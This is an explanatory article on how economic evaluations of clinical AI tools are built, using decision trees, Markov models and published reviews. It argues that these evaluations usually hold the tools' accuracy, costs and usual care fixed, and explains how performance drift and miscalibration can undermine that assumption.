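# Economic evaluations of clinical AI: what they miss by assuming that performance, costs and practice stay fixed

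## How an economic evaluation turns accuracy into value

An economic evaluation in health care compares the costs and health effects of two or more ways of providing care. Health systems need these comparisons because their budgets are limited, and money a hospital spends on one test or drug cannot be spent on another. Governments and insurers use the results in health technology assessment (HTA), the formal process for deciding whether a technology is worth paying for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this work for the National Health Service (NHS).

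Clinical AI is software that learns from patient data to read scans, flag disease or predict who will become ill. Its developers usually report its accuracy, which measures neither costs nor health. A patient benefits from a correct result only if someone acts on it and the action helps. NICE therefore treats accuracy statistics as intermediate measures, useful for predicting later outcomes. Few trials follow patients from a test to their final health outcomes, so analysts usually combine separate studies of how accurate the test is, how many patients take up treatment and what the treatment achieves. This is called linked-evidence modelling.

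### Accuracy, health and money

Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Most AI tools produce a score, and whoever sets up the tool chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so it catches more ill people and leads to more unnecessary examinations of healthy people.

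Analysts measure health effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY equals one year of life in full health. Each state of health has a weight, called a utility, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The analyst multiplies this weight by the time a person spends in that state, so eight years at a utility of 0.75 equal six QALYs.

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra health it brings, compared with the alternative. A payer compares the ICER with its threshold, the most it will spend to gain one QALY. After a government decision, NICE raised the threshold for its technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines, to a range of £25,000 to £35,000. The increase does not currently apply to its separate programme for devices, diagnostics and digital tools, which would normally assess an AI screening tool.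 In that programme, NICE generally considers an option cost-effective if its ICER is below £20,000, and wants a stronger case the further the ICER rises above that.

Net benefit puts the same ingredients into one sum of money:

Net benefit = (extra QALYs × payer threshold) − extra cost

A positive net benefit means that the health gained is worth more to the payer than it costs. Net benefit is easier to work with than the ICER because analysts can add it up over years and rank several options by it. It also avoids the ambiguity of a low ICER, which is favourable for an option that costs more and improves health but unfavourable for one that saves money and worsens health, because the payer then saves little for each QALY lost.

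The answer also depends on what the analyst counts. The perspective determines whose costs are included. NICE includes spending by the NHS and social services but leaves out lost earnings, while a societal perspective would include lost earnings, travel and care by relatives. The time horizon is the period over which costs and effects are counted. NICE asks for one long enough to capture every important difference between the options, which means a lifetime if they differ in survival. Discounting converts future amounts to their present value. At NICE's rate of 3.5% a year, $1,000 ten years from now counts as about $709.

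Budget impact is a separate calculation of the change in the payer's total spending, with no value set on health. It shows whether the payer can afford the technology.

### A decision tree, with an invented tool

A decision tree is the simplest way to combine these pieces. An invented screening tool (the example tool), with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, screens 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 are ill. Usual care finds 700 of them and AI-assisted care finds 800, so sensitivity rises from 70% to 80%, while specificity stays the same. Each extra case found is worth $10,000 after treatment costs, and the licence costs $40 per patient.

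The tree starts on the left with a square representing the decision between usual care and AI-assisted care. Each choice leads to a series of circles, which represent chance events. At the first circle the patient is either ill, with probability 0.10, or healthy, with probability 0.90. At the next circle the test comes back positive or negative, with probabilities that depend on its accuracy. For an ill patient, the probability of a positive result is 0.80 with the tool and 0.70 without it. The probabilities at each circle must sum to 1. Every path ends in a triangle holding the costs and health of a patient who followed it. The analyst then works from right to left, multiplies each end value by the probability of reaching it, and adds up the products for each choice.

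For the example tool this takes a few lines. Healthy patients get the same results in both arms, so only the licence distinguishes them. The probability that a patient is ill and that the clinic finds the illness is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 with the tool and 0.07 without it. The difference of 0.01, times $10,000, is $100 per patient screened. The licence takes $40 of that and leaves $60. Over five years, undiscounted, the tool finds 500 extra cases worth $5.0m and costs $2.0m in licences, for a net benefit of $3.0m. (Discounting at 3.5% from the end of the first year would make it about $2.7m.)

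That $3.0m comes from a static evaluation, which holds the AI tool's accuracy, cost and use constant over the whole period modelled.

The $10,000 per case comes from a net benefit calculation. If finding a case early gains 0.3 QALYs and adds $5,000 in treatment costs, and the payer's threshold is $50,000 per QALY, the net benefit is 0.3 × $50,000 − $5,000 = $10,000. On those figures, the payer spends an extra $400,000 a year on licences and $500,000 on treatment, and gains 30 QALYs. The ICER is $30,000 per QALY, which is below the threshold, but the budget impact is still $900,000 a year.

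The result also depends on where the tree ends. *Evaluation of a Community-Based AI-Assisted Visual Impairment Screening Model*, a trial protocol, describes a tree built from prevalence, sensitivity and specificity that ends at the referral decision, on the assumption that later costs are equal in both arms. That assumption is reasonable if both arms refer the same patients, but if the AI finds more disease, more patients are treated, and the tree omits both the cost and the benefit of their treatment.

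### Markov models

A decision tree works well when the consequences arrive soon. Chronic disease lasts for decades, and a tree with new branches for every year quickly becomes unmanageable. For these longer periods, analysts use a Markov model, which sorts patients into a few health states and moves them between states in fixed steps called cycles, often a year long. *Economic evaluations of artificial intelligence-based healthcare interventions* (Vithlani, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the modelling in published evaluations of clinical AI used decision trees, Markov models or a combination of the two.

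*An Introductory Tutorial on Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (Alarid-Escudero, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2020) teaches the method with a hypothetical disease with four states: Healthy, Sick, Sicker and Dead. Among people who survive the year, 15% of the Healthy become Sick, 50% of the Sick recover and 10.5% of the Sick become Sicker. Nobody recovers from Sicker. The annual risk of death is about 0.2% for the Healthy, 0.6% for the Sick and 2% for the Sicker. For 10,000 people who start out Healthy, these figures produce the following results.

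| End of year | Healthy | Sick | Sicker | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8,483 | 1,497 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 7,940 | 1,858 | 156 | 46 |

To get QALYs, the analyst multiplies the number of people in each state by that state's utility (1 for Healthy, 0.75 for Sick, 0.5 for Sicker). To get costs, the analyst multiplies the same numbers by the annual cost of each state ($2,000, $4,000 and $15,000). Year 2 comes to about 9,412 QALYs and $25.7m, or 8,871 QALYs and $24.2m after discounting at 3%. Repeating this for 75 years and adding up the results gives the lifetime totals for one way of providing care. The analyst then runs the model again for the alternative and compares the totals.

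In the model, a treatment changes the probability of moving from one health state to another. One treatment in the tutorial cuts the rate of progression from Sick to Sicker by 40%, which lowers the yearly probability from 10.5% to about 6.4%. A diagnostic tool's sensitivity determines how many people get the treatment and therefore face the lower probability.

In a Markov model, a person's next move depends only on their present state, not on how or when they reached it. The basic version also keeps every probability the same from year to year. Alarid-Escudero and colleagues present that version as a starting point and think most health care problems need one in which probabilities, costs and utilities vary over time, for instance because the risk of death rises with age. An analyst can lower an AI tool's sensitivity each year in the same way, so the mathematics does not require its accuracy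 to stay constant.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs, which need not include a test's sensitivity, to see whether the conclusion still holds. A one-way analysis changes only one input. If the example tool found 40 extra cases a year instead of 100, their value would be $400,000, the same as the cost of the licence, and the net benefit would be zero. NICE calls such a point a switching value. Here it corresponds to a sensitivity of 74%, six points below the assumed 80%.

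A probabilistic analysis varies all the uncertain inputs at once. A computer draws each one from a range of plausible values, thousands of times, and the analyst reports how often each option comes out best. Sensitivity and specificity are usually correlated, and both can vary with how people use the test, so NICE advises against simply giving each a point estimate and a distribution.

A probabilistic analysis covers only the uncertainty that the analyst has put into the model, which is an important limit for AI. If each run draws one value for sensitivity and applies it for thirty years, even ten thousand runs will not show the effect of sensitivity falling in year three.

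### Why the most accurate setting was not the best value

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, applied these methods to screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. They used data from 251,535 people with diabetes in a national Chinese screening programme, where human graders had found disease serious enough for referral in 7.44%. The team varied the cut-offs of a single AI model to obtain 1,100 pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and simulated 30 years of annual screening at each pair. They used a decision tree for the screening result and a Markov model for patients' moves between non-referable disease, referable disease, treated disease, blindness and death. They assumed that many flagged patients would go untreated, as often happens in practice. Half would attend an eye examination, and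 70% of those offered treatment would accept it, so 100 correct flags in a year led to 35 treatments.

The comparator in this study is the same AI at its most accurate setting, with a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%. The study did not compare the AI with human grading, and it included "no screening" only as a side reference. The results therefore show the value of one cut-off relative to another, but not whether AI screening is better than screening by people.

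| Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88.2% | 90.3% | −$5.5m | −1,490 | −$40m |
| 93.3% (comparator) | 87.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 94.7% | 85.6% | $4.2m | 409 | $8m |
| 95.8% | 82.4% | $10.7m | 699 | $11m |
| 96.3% | 80.4% | $14.8m | 839 | $11m |

The best-value setting had a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 80.4%. It cost $17,681 per extra QALY, against a threshold of $30,828, three times China's output per person. Its sensitivity and specificity sum to 176.7 points and the comparator's to 181.0, so it is less accurate by the usual measure. That measure gives a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity equal weight, although their consequences are very different. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, some travel and the loss of part of a day. A patient whose disease the AI misses goes untreated and faces a yearly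 risk of blindness 4.5 times that of a treated patient. At a prevalence of 8%, moving from the comparator to the best-value setting adds 16,909 false alarms and avoids 604 missed cases. That is 28 more false alarms for each extra case found, which is still worthwhile at this threshold.

The change is worth making, but only by a small margin. The 839 QALYs amount to about 29 hours of full health per person over 30 years, and in the team's probabilistic analysis the setting had a 55% chance of being the best choice. The last step in the table, from 95.8% to 96.3% sensitivity, costs about $29,400 per QALY on its own, just under the threshold. If the threshold were equal to output per person, the best setting would have a sensitivity about two percentage points lower and a specificity about six percentage points higher. The best sensitivity also differed by location, at 94.7% in rural areas and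 96.9% in cities.

Wang and colleagues also report a minimum performance for the AI to be cost-saving or cost-effective: 88.2% sensitivity and 80.4% specificity. The two figures come from opposite ends of the table, so together they don't set a pass mark for a single tool. A tool with both would miss as many cases as the setting in the first row and raise as many false alarms as the one in the last. The 88.2% figure is also a weak minimum on its own. That setting qualifies because it saves $5.5m, but it loses 1,490 QALYs, which are worth about $46m at the study's threshold of $30,828 per QALY. Its ICER of $3,719 is the amount the payer would save for each QALY lost, so a low ICER is a bad result here.

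Sensitivity does not matter most for every disease. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, specificity affected the result most, because false alarms lead to further imaging and biopsies. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, did compare AI with care without it, in the British breast screening programme, where two people normally read each mammogram. Adding AI to the two readers gained the most health but cost £317,423 per QALY, many times the study's £20,000 threshold. AI reading alone had the highest net benefit, about £161 per woman more than current practice. Its estimated health gain was 0.00009 QALYs per woman, with a margin of error that includes a loss. At £20,000 per QALY, that gain is worth £1.80. Nearly all the rest of the £161 comes from lower costs, mainly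 because staff no longer read the images, so the result depends far more on the costs of the readers and the software than on the small difference in health.

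## What published evaluations hold constant

A Markov model can use a different sensitivity for each year, but analysts seldom do this. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) covers 19 studies of clinical AI from 2020 to 2024, most of which reported good value. In Britain, using an algorithm to choose whom to screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, cost about £5,000 per QALY. AI-assisted colonoscopy was projected to save Japan $149.2m a year. One exception was glaucoma screening in rural China, which cut blindness by a third but did not recover its costs. El Arab and Al Moosa classed 12 of the 19 studies as dynamic or semi-dynamic and 7 as static, which at first sight suggests that nearly two-thirds of evaluations already allow for change.

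### What the word "dynamic" covers

Their supplementary table, *Summary of Studies Categorized by Modeling Approach*, lists each study's label. Ten of the 12 dynamic studies use a Markov model, alone or joined to a decision tree. The other two are a simulation of individual patients and a three-year projection for a national population. None of the seven static studies uses a Markov model. They are two decision trees, two cost comparisons, a regression analysis of one health plan's records, a comparison of statistical models for prostate cancer survival, and a conceptual framework that evaluates no particular tool. In practice, the label mostly shows whether a model follows patients through time.

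The notes to the table define dynamic models as those with adaptive features "such as learning curves or time-dependent transition probabilities". A learning curve describes how the tool gets better or worse with use, whereas a time-dependent transition probability usually describes the patient, who is more likely to die at 80 than at 60. Under this definition, a model can easily count as dynamic because the patient's risks change over time, even if it has no learning curve for the tool.

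El Arab and Al Moosa's text does not fit well with their count. They write that most of the decision models used fixed transition probabilities, which the table treats as a sign of a static model. They also conclude that dynamic modelling points to sustained long-term value, but models that follow only the patients cannot support that conclusion because they contain no information about how the tool performs in later years.

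### Twenty years of patients, one scan

The clearest test is a study of CT screening for lung cancer that is labelled dynamic and has a 20-year horizon. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Support in Computed Tomography-Based Lung Cancer Screening*, Ziegelmayer, Graf and colleagues (2022) compared radiologists with an AI system at a 60-year-old smoker's first scan. They took all the accuracy figures from one study published in 2019. Sensitivity was 77.9% for the radiologists and 97.7% for the AI, and specificity was 87.7% and 98.4%.

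Each year after the scan, the simulated patients can move between states such as undetected cancer, cancer after surgery, incurable cancer and death. The probabilities of several of these moves change with time. The risk of death rises with age, and a missed cancer has a 15% chance of being detected in the first year, 40% in the second and 100% in the third. Surgeons can remove 75% of the cancers found early and 26% of those found late. But the AI reads only one scan, at the start of the 20 years, and the model follows only the patients after that.

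The AI arm came out $68 cheaper per person and gained about 0.01 QALYs. Ziegelmayer and colleagues had set the price of the AI at zero, so they then worked out how much a payer could afford to spend on it. Up to $68 per patient, the AI still saves money. Up to $1,240, it costs no more than $100,000 per QALY. (El Arab and Al Moosa run these two limits together and describe the tool as cost-saving up to $1,240 a scan.)

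Later deterioration in the software doesn't affect the people scanned on the first day, but a health system buys software to screen a new group every year. The result applies to the group screened in year five only if the AI reads scans as well then as it did in the 2019 study. A rough calculation from the paper's inputs shows that a fall in the AI's specificity from 98.4% to about 95.3% would eliminate the whole $68 saving, even if the software were free, because each false alarm costs $2,256 and about 97% of the people screened have no cancer. That specificity would still be far above the radiologists' 87.7%. The AI would also still be good value at $100,000 per QALY, because most of its net benefit comes from better health.

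Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, single out Ziegelmayer and colleagues' paper for taking its accuracy from one study and keeping it constant. They add that the AI in that study beat the radiologists only when no earlier scans were available, and that the two performed equally well when the radiologists could see a patient's previous scans. Xie and colleagues therefore think the result may be too optimistic for repeated screening. The warning is fair, but Ziegelmayer and colleagues had confined their analysis to the first scan for this reason and listed this as a limitation. Their 20-year horizon therefore does not represent 20 years of AI use.

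Other studies with the dynamic label follow the same pattern. The table draws on notes that Vithlani and colleagues made on four of them.

| Use of the AI | Period modelled | What changes over time | Basis for the AI's performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding blocked arteries in stroke, UK | Lifetime | Patients' disability and survival | An assumption about how many missed blockages the AI would catch |
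| Diabetic eye screening, rural China | 35 years | Progression of eye disease to blindness | One paper |
| Glaucoma screening, rural China | 15 years | Progression to glaucoma and blindness | Published literature, with no reported variation |
| Predicting breast cancer risk, US | Lifetime | Women's health after screening | Five years of data, extended to ten |

The breast cancer study comes closest to addressing time, since its analysts had to decide how long the AI's prediction would remain useful. They assumed twice the period for which they had evidence. In the stroke and diabetic eye studies, the analysts varied the AI's performance and their conclusions held.

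That kind of one-way test offers more protection than it may seem to. If a tool is still worth buying when its accuracy is poor from the first day, it is also worth buying when its accuracy only gradually declines to the same level. The protection depends on how low an accuracy the analyst tries. A range based on the original study's margin of error reflects how many patients the researchers tested, not how much the tool might change in ten years.

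Evaluations of screening programmes that test the same people repeatedly rely much more heavily on the assumption that performance stays fixed. In the diabetic retinopathy study by Wang and colleagues, a patient has the same chance of a correct result in the thirtieth annual round as in the first.

### What the other reviews found

Teali, Kolasa and colleagues looked specifically for change in the tool, and their result was very different from El Arab and Al Moosa's 12 out of 19. Their conference abstract from May 2026, *Economic Value of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, covers 34 evaluations, 27 of them based on models. None modelled the AI's learning over time or reported how the patients in the training data differed from those the tool would serve. Their search ran to February 2025, only a month later than El Arab and Al Moosa's, so the difference in period is unlikely to explain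 the gap.

Wieman, Ramaekers and colleagues, a group centred on Maastricht University, reached the same result with a different method in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Assessment in Economic Evaluations of AI-Based Health Technologies*, presented in November 2025. They listed three uncertainties that are common with AI. A tool may perform differently in a new setting, its effect depends on how clinicians work with it, and the evidence about it goes out of date quickly because the technology changes. They then checked how the evaluations in an earlier systematic review had handled each one. Some had dealt with new settings and with clinicians, but none had dealt with the changing technology.

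Two reviews from 2026 cover narrower fields. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations*, looked at 17 studies of AI in cancer screening and diagnosis, most often built on Markov models. They found that the studies did not adequately address how the AI learns over time. The main analyses generally favoured AI, but the sensitivity analyses were less consistent. Gao, Hong and colleagues, in *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults*, covered 40 evaluations published up to July 2026. They wrote that analysts rarely considered learning or improvement in the tool, but gave no count. Theirs is the most recent of these reviews, which suggests that the omission has persisted despite several years of criticism.

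The results in these reviews are mostly favourable. Gao and colleagues report that AI saved money in 21 of their 40 evaluations and was cost-effective in another 17. One of the two exceptions was a robotic seal for people with dementia, which cost much more than an ordinary plush toy and did little more for their health. Teali and colleagues found AI cost-effective, under at least one perspective or scenario, in 27 of the 30 studies that reported an ICER.

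Van Kessel (2026), in *A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, found a much lower share, with 36% of 98 evaluations clearly favoring the AI. The share was 44% among the 51 high-quality evaluations, which implies a little over a quarter among the rest.

Much of the gap probably comes from the reviews' different criteria. Van Kessel used a dominance matrix, which compares costs and effects directly. A tool that improves health at an acceptable extra cost does not normally count as clearly favourable in such a matrix, whereas the other reviews count it as cost-effective. The fairer comparison is with the studies in which AI was both cheaper and at least as good, which made up 18 of 30 for Teali and colleagues and about half for Gao and colleagues. Van Kessel's 36% is still lower. Gao and colleagues warn that unfavourable evaluations may go unpublished,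 and that analysts may prefer to study tools they expect to do well.

The reviews also share many of their studies. For example, the same stroke and colonoscopy evaluations appear in the reviews by El Arab and Al Moosa, Vithlani and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues. The reviews' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, and adding their totals together would count some studies more than once. The better results among high-quality studies are evidence that careless work alone does not produce the favourable findings, but they do not show that those studies allowed the tool's accuracy to vary.

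### Why analysts keep accuracy fixed

Most analysts have only one accuracy figure to work with. In a typical accuracy study, researchers run the tool on patients whose true diagnosis is known and report its sensitivity and specificity. The result describes one version of the tool, on one group of patients, at one time. In *Systematic Review of Health Economic Evaluations Focused on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Voets, Veltman and colleagues (2022) found nine model-based evaluations published between 2016 and early 2021. Six took their inputs from a single source, and for two of them that source was the same group or institution. The analysts in all nine studies varied their inputs, but none reported how they had handled structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the model, such as whether accuracy should be one number or a different number each year.

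Data over time are scarce partly because the tools are so new. Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, rated the tools in 117 evaluations on a nine-level scale of readiness for clinical use. They placed 63% at levels 4 and 5, an early stage of development, and found little validation in real practice. Until hospitals have used a tool for years, there is no record of its improvement or decline for analysts to model. Hospitals hesitate to adopt a tool without evidence of its value, but evidence over time can only come from hospitals that have adopted it. Xie and colleagues want accuracy studies of AI tests to report performance over time, or at least to discuss the lack of such data, but they concede that the data are hard to get when even pilot projects face obstacles.

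Reviewers' checklists do little to discourage the practice. El Arab and Al Moosa scored the 19 studies they reviewed on two of them. CHEERS 2022 has 28 items on how fully a paper reports its methods, and the Drummond checklist has ten questions about the quality of an evaluation, such as whether the analysts described the alternatives clearly and measured costs accurately. The studies scored between 21 and 27 on CHEERS and 8 or 9 on Drummond, and El Arab and Al Moosa concluded that their overall quality was high. Neither checklist has an item on whether the tool's accuracy will last.

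The lung cancer study scored 25 out of 28 and 9 out of 10. Vithlani and colleagues, using NICE's appraisal checklist, judged the same study to have "very serious limitations", because changes to specificity and to the price of the AI could turn it from cost-saving to not cost-effective. The verdicts differ so much because the scores depend partly on whether a study includes a sensitivity analysis, whereas Vithlani and colleagues considered its result. Ziegelmayer and colleagues report a milder outcome for their main case, in which the AI was free and changing the specificity made the ICER positive but never took it above $100,000. The conceptual framework, which has no results of its own, still scored 8 out of 10 on the Drummond checklist. Voets and colleagues had pointed out three years earlier that a checklist can confirm that a component is present without showing that the analysts handled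 it correctly.

Later reviews also gave favourable scores to evaluations with gaps in their modelling. Teali and colleagues rated quality on the Drummond checklist as moderate to high, although none of the studies they reviewed had modelled learning. Gao and colleagues gave 40 evaluations an average of 85.7 out of 100 for methods, although 21 of them did not report checking the model's predictions against other evidence. Analysts therefore lose few marks for holding accuracy constant, and they have no data with which to model changes in it.

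### Which way the error runs

If an AI tool gets better with experience, a static model understates its value by leaving out the improvement. El Arab and Al Moosa are therefore wrong to reason that static models may overstate the value of AI because they leave out its adaptive learning. Vithlani and colleagues conclude instead that existing evaluations may have missed some of AI's value, since analysts often assume that a medicine's effect wanes, whereas an AI tool that learns could become more effective.

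Their argument depends on the tool learning, but in medicine it usually does not learn from one patient to the next. Xie and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates AI tools whose algorithm is locked, meaning that it stays the same until the developer changes it. Patients, scanners and clinical habits still change between updates. A locked tool's accuracy can rise by chance, for instance if the patients become easier to diagnose, but the tool itself improves only when someone pays for an update and the update works.

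A better argument from the same review is that evaluations overstate economic benefits because many omit costs such as integration and maintenance. That error is unrelated to learning and would remain even if every tool kept its accuracy.

For the example tool, the direction depends on what changes. The tool finds 100 extra cases a year, each worth $10,000, and its static net benefit over five years is $3.0m. In the table below, each gradual change begins in the second year and continues at the same rate. One percentage point of sensitivity equals ten patients a year. The rates are invented and set equal to make the effects easy to compare.

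| What changes | Extra cases in five years | Licences | Net benefit | The static $3.0m is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool loses 1 point of sensitivity a year | 400 | $2.0m | $2.0m | $1.0m too high |
| The tool gains 1 point a year | 600 | $2.0m | $4.0m | $1.0m too low |
| The licence falls by $5 per patient a year | 500 | $1.5m | $3.5m | $0.5m too low |
| Usual care gains 1 point a year | 400 | $2.0m | $2.0m | $1.0m too high |
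| A stronger model, finding 850 cases a year at the same price, replaces the tool in year four | 600 | $2.0m | $4.0m | $1.0m too low |

A gradual change matters more over a longer period. If the tool loses one point a year, the static figure is correct in the first year, $100,000 too high in the second and $400,000 too high in the fifth. An evaluation can safely ignore a slow decline over a one-year horizon, but not if it applies the same accuracy to 30 annual rounds of screening.

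An AI tool's value depends on the difference between the arm that uses it and the arm that receives usual care, so better usual care reduces that value just as a decline in the tool's performance would. If radiologists get better scanners or more training, they find some of the cases that the AI would have added, and the payer gets less for the same licence. The loss is smaller if the improvement also helps the clinicians who use the AI, because both arms then improve. The price of usual care matters too. The second failure in Gao and colleagues' review was an AI programme for diabetic eye screening in urban China, where human graders were cheap enough that replacing them saved little. If their wages rose, the same software with the same accuracy would become better value.

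Prices are less predictable than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues expect the cost of an AI system to change through updates, licensing terms, economies of scale and maintenance, some of which raise it. Most analysts in their review had no observed price. Of the 32 studies of screening and diagnosis, only six based the AI's cost on resource use recorded in a trial, and many assumed a figure. A falling price can also hide falling accuracy. If the example tool's accuracy drops one point a year while its licence drops by $5 a year, the net benefit is $2.5m, and a budget holder who watches only the programme's cost will see it improving.

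If a newer model replaces the tool, the static figure can be too low or too high, depending on what the payer is evaluating. It is too low for the screening programme as a whole, because patients get a better model from year four. It is too high for the original product, which yields $600,000 a year for only three years, or $1.8m, and any money spent on installing it has less time to pay off. If the clinic keeps the old tool, it still gets the full $3.0m compared with usual care. But usual care is the wrong comparison from year four, because the clinic gives up $1.0m that the newer model would have brought over the last two years.

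## Performance drift

In the previous table, a tool that lost one point of sensitivity a year was worth a third less over five years than the static figure. This is an example of performance drift, a change in a deployed model's accuracy, usually a decline, as patients, data or clinical practice change. A locked model keeps producing scores even when they no longer suit the patients, so clinicians may get no sign that its accuracy has fallen.

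### What changes around a fixed model

A diagnostic model relates a patient's features X, such as age, blood results or the pixels of a scan, to an outcome Y, such as having a disease. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes three ways the data can shift between training and use.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients, P(X) | The risk of a patient with given features, P(Y given X) | A model trained on elderly people serves younger ones |
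| Label shift | How common the disease is, P(Y) | What ill and healthy patients look like, P(X given Y) | An outbreak makes the disease more common |
| Concept shift | The risk of a patient with given features, P(Y given X) | The mix of patients, P(X) | New guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same features |

Label shift is easy to overlook in an economic model because it does not change sensitivity or specificity. If the share of ill patients at the example tool's clinic fell from 10% to 8%, the tool would still find 80% of them and usual care would still find 70%. But the number of extra cases the tool finds would fall from 100 to 80 a year, and the yearly net benefit from $600,000 to $400,000. Label shift also makes the predicted risks inaccurate. Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and used at one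 where 20% do. By Bayes' rule, a patient at the second hospital with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of 36%.

A model can still rank patients well after considerable concept shift, although this kind of shift sounds the most damaging because the relationships the model learned no longer hold. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* covers intensive care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death, 15 differed between the earlier and later years. A model with fixed weights still ranked the later patients well, because the changes partly cancelled each other out, but it predicted too many deaths overall.

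A clinical AI's performance can change with the equipment even when the patients stay the same. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on British screening data. The AI would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer scanner by the same manufacturer. Software updates can have a similar effect. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports that some models for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound still performed well after an update to the imaging software and others did not. Differences in equipment and settings are common in practice. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found a range of software versions, image settings and radiation doses across 498 British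 machines, but did not measure how these affect an AI tool's accuracy.

Changes in coding can alter the recorded outcome even when the patients and the model stay the same. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes at two German hospitals. They had to choose their training years carefully because mislabelling had made the recorded incidence vary from year to year. If a hospital starts to code sepsis more broadly, a model's measured sensitivity can fall even though its predictions are unchanged.

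Finally, data can arrive late or not at all. A model that uses a blood result will still produce a risk estimate if the laboratory has not finished, but from less information. In the extreme case, the model never runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. When the label on one type of scan changed, the software that routes images no longer recognised the scan, and one algorithm stopped running. A change to the IT architecture stopped another. Staff noticed because they check the number of runs every week. If the example tool stopped unnoticed for a month, the clinic would lose about $83,000 in health gains and might still owe the licence fee.

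### How calibration can fail while AUROC holds

Researchers usually track a model's accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients, regardless of the size of the scores. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates of illness. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to be ill.

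A small invented case shows how far the two can come apart. A clinic has 1,000 patients, 89 of them ill, and treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 12%. At first the predictions are correct. Then something shifts and the model doubles everyone's odds of disease, or else halves them. (Odds are the risk divided by its complement, so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.)

| Patients | Ill | Correct prediction | Odds doubled | Odds halved |
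| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 24 | 8% | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| 150 | 30 | 20% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The number of patients the clinic treats changes a great deal, but the AUROC remains constant because the order of the four groups stays the same.

| Result | Correct prediction | Odds doubled | Odds halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
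| Patients above 12% | 200 | 500 | 50 |
| Ill patients among them | 55 | 79 | 25 |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 89% | 28% |
| Specificity | 84% | 54% | 97% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the odds doubled, the clinic treats 300 more people to reach 24 more who are ill. With the odds halved, it misses 30 people it used to treat. An economic model needs the sensitivity and specificity at the clinic's cut-off, so a stable AUROC doesn't justify keeping them fixed.

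The British mammography AI had a mild version of this problem. Kelly and colleagues set its cut-off on images from 2016, then ran it at two London screening services in 2023 without showing the results to the staff who read the mammograms. The AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, so the AI ranked the women as well as before. But at the old cut-off it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team moved the cut-off, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. Had the AI been making real recall decisions, the extra recalls would have made the first two weeks expensive.

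Emergency departments provide a clearer case, because managers forecast beds by adding up the predicted admission risks of everyone in the waiting room. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits to one Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 in the training data to an average of 0.875, so anyone who watched only that measure would have thought the model was improving. But the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.4. The 0.04 makes the model look better than it was, since it comes from the data used to build it, but seven beds a day is a lot for a medium-sized hospital to staff or go without.

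*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* follows a model from 2016 that predicts severe tooth loss in American survey data. The model's AUROC fell from 0.864 to 0.850 by 2024, a change few people would act on. Over the same period, actual cases fell from 101 to 79 for every 100 predicted, so a dental programme that relied on the predictions would have budgeted for about a quarter too many patients. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUROC of a fixed model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error grew from 2.7 to 10.6.

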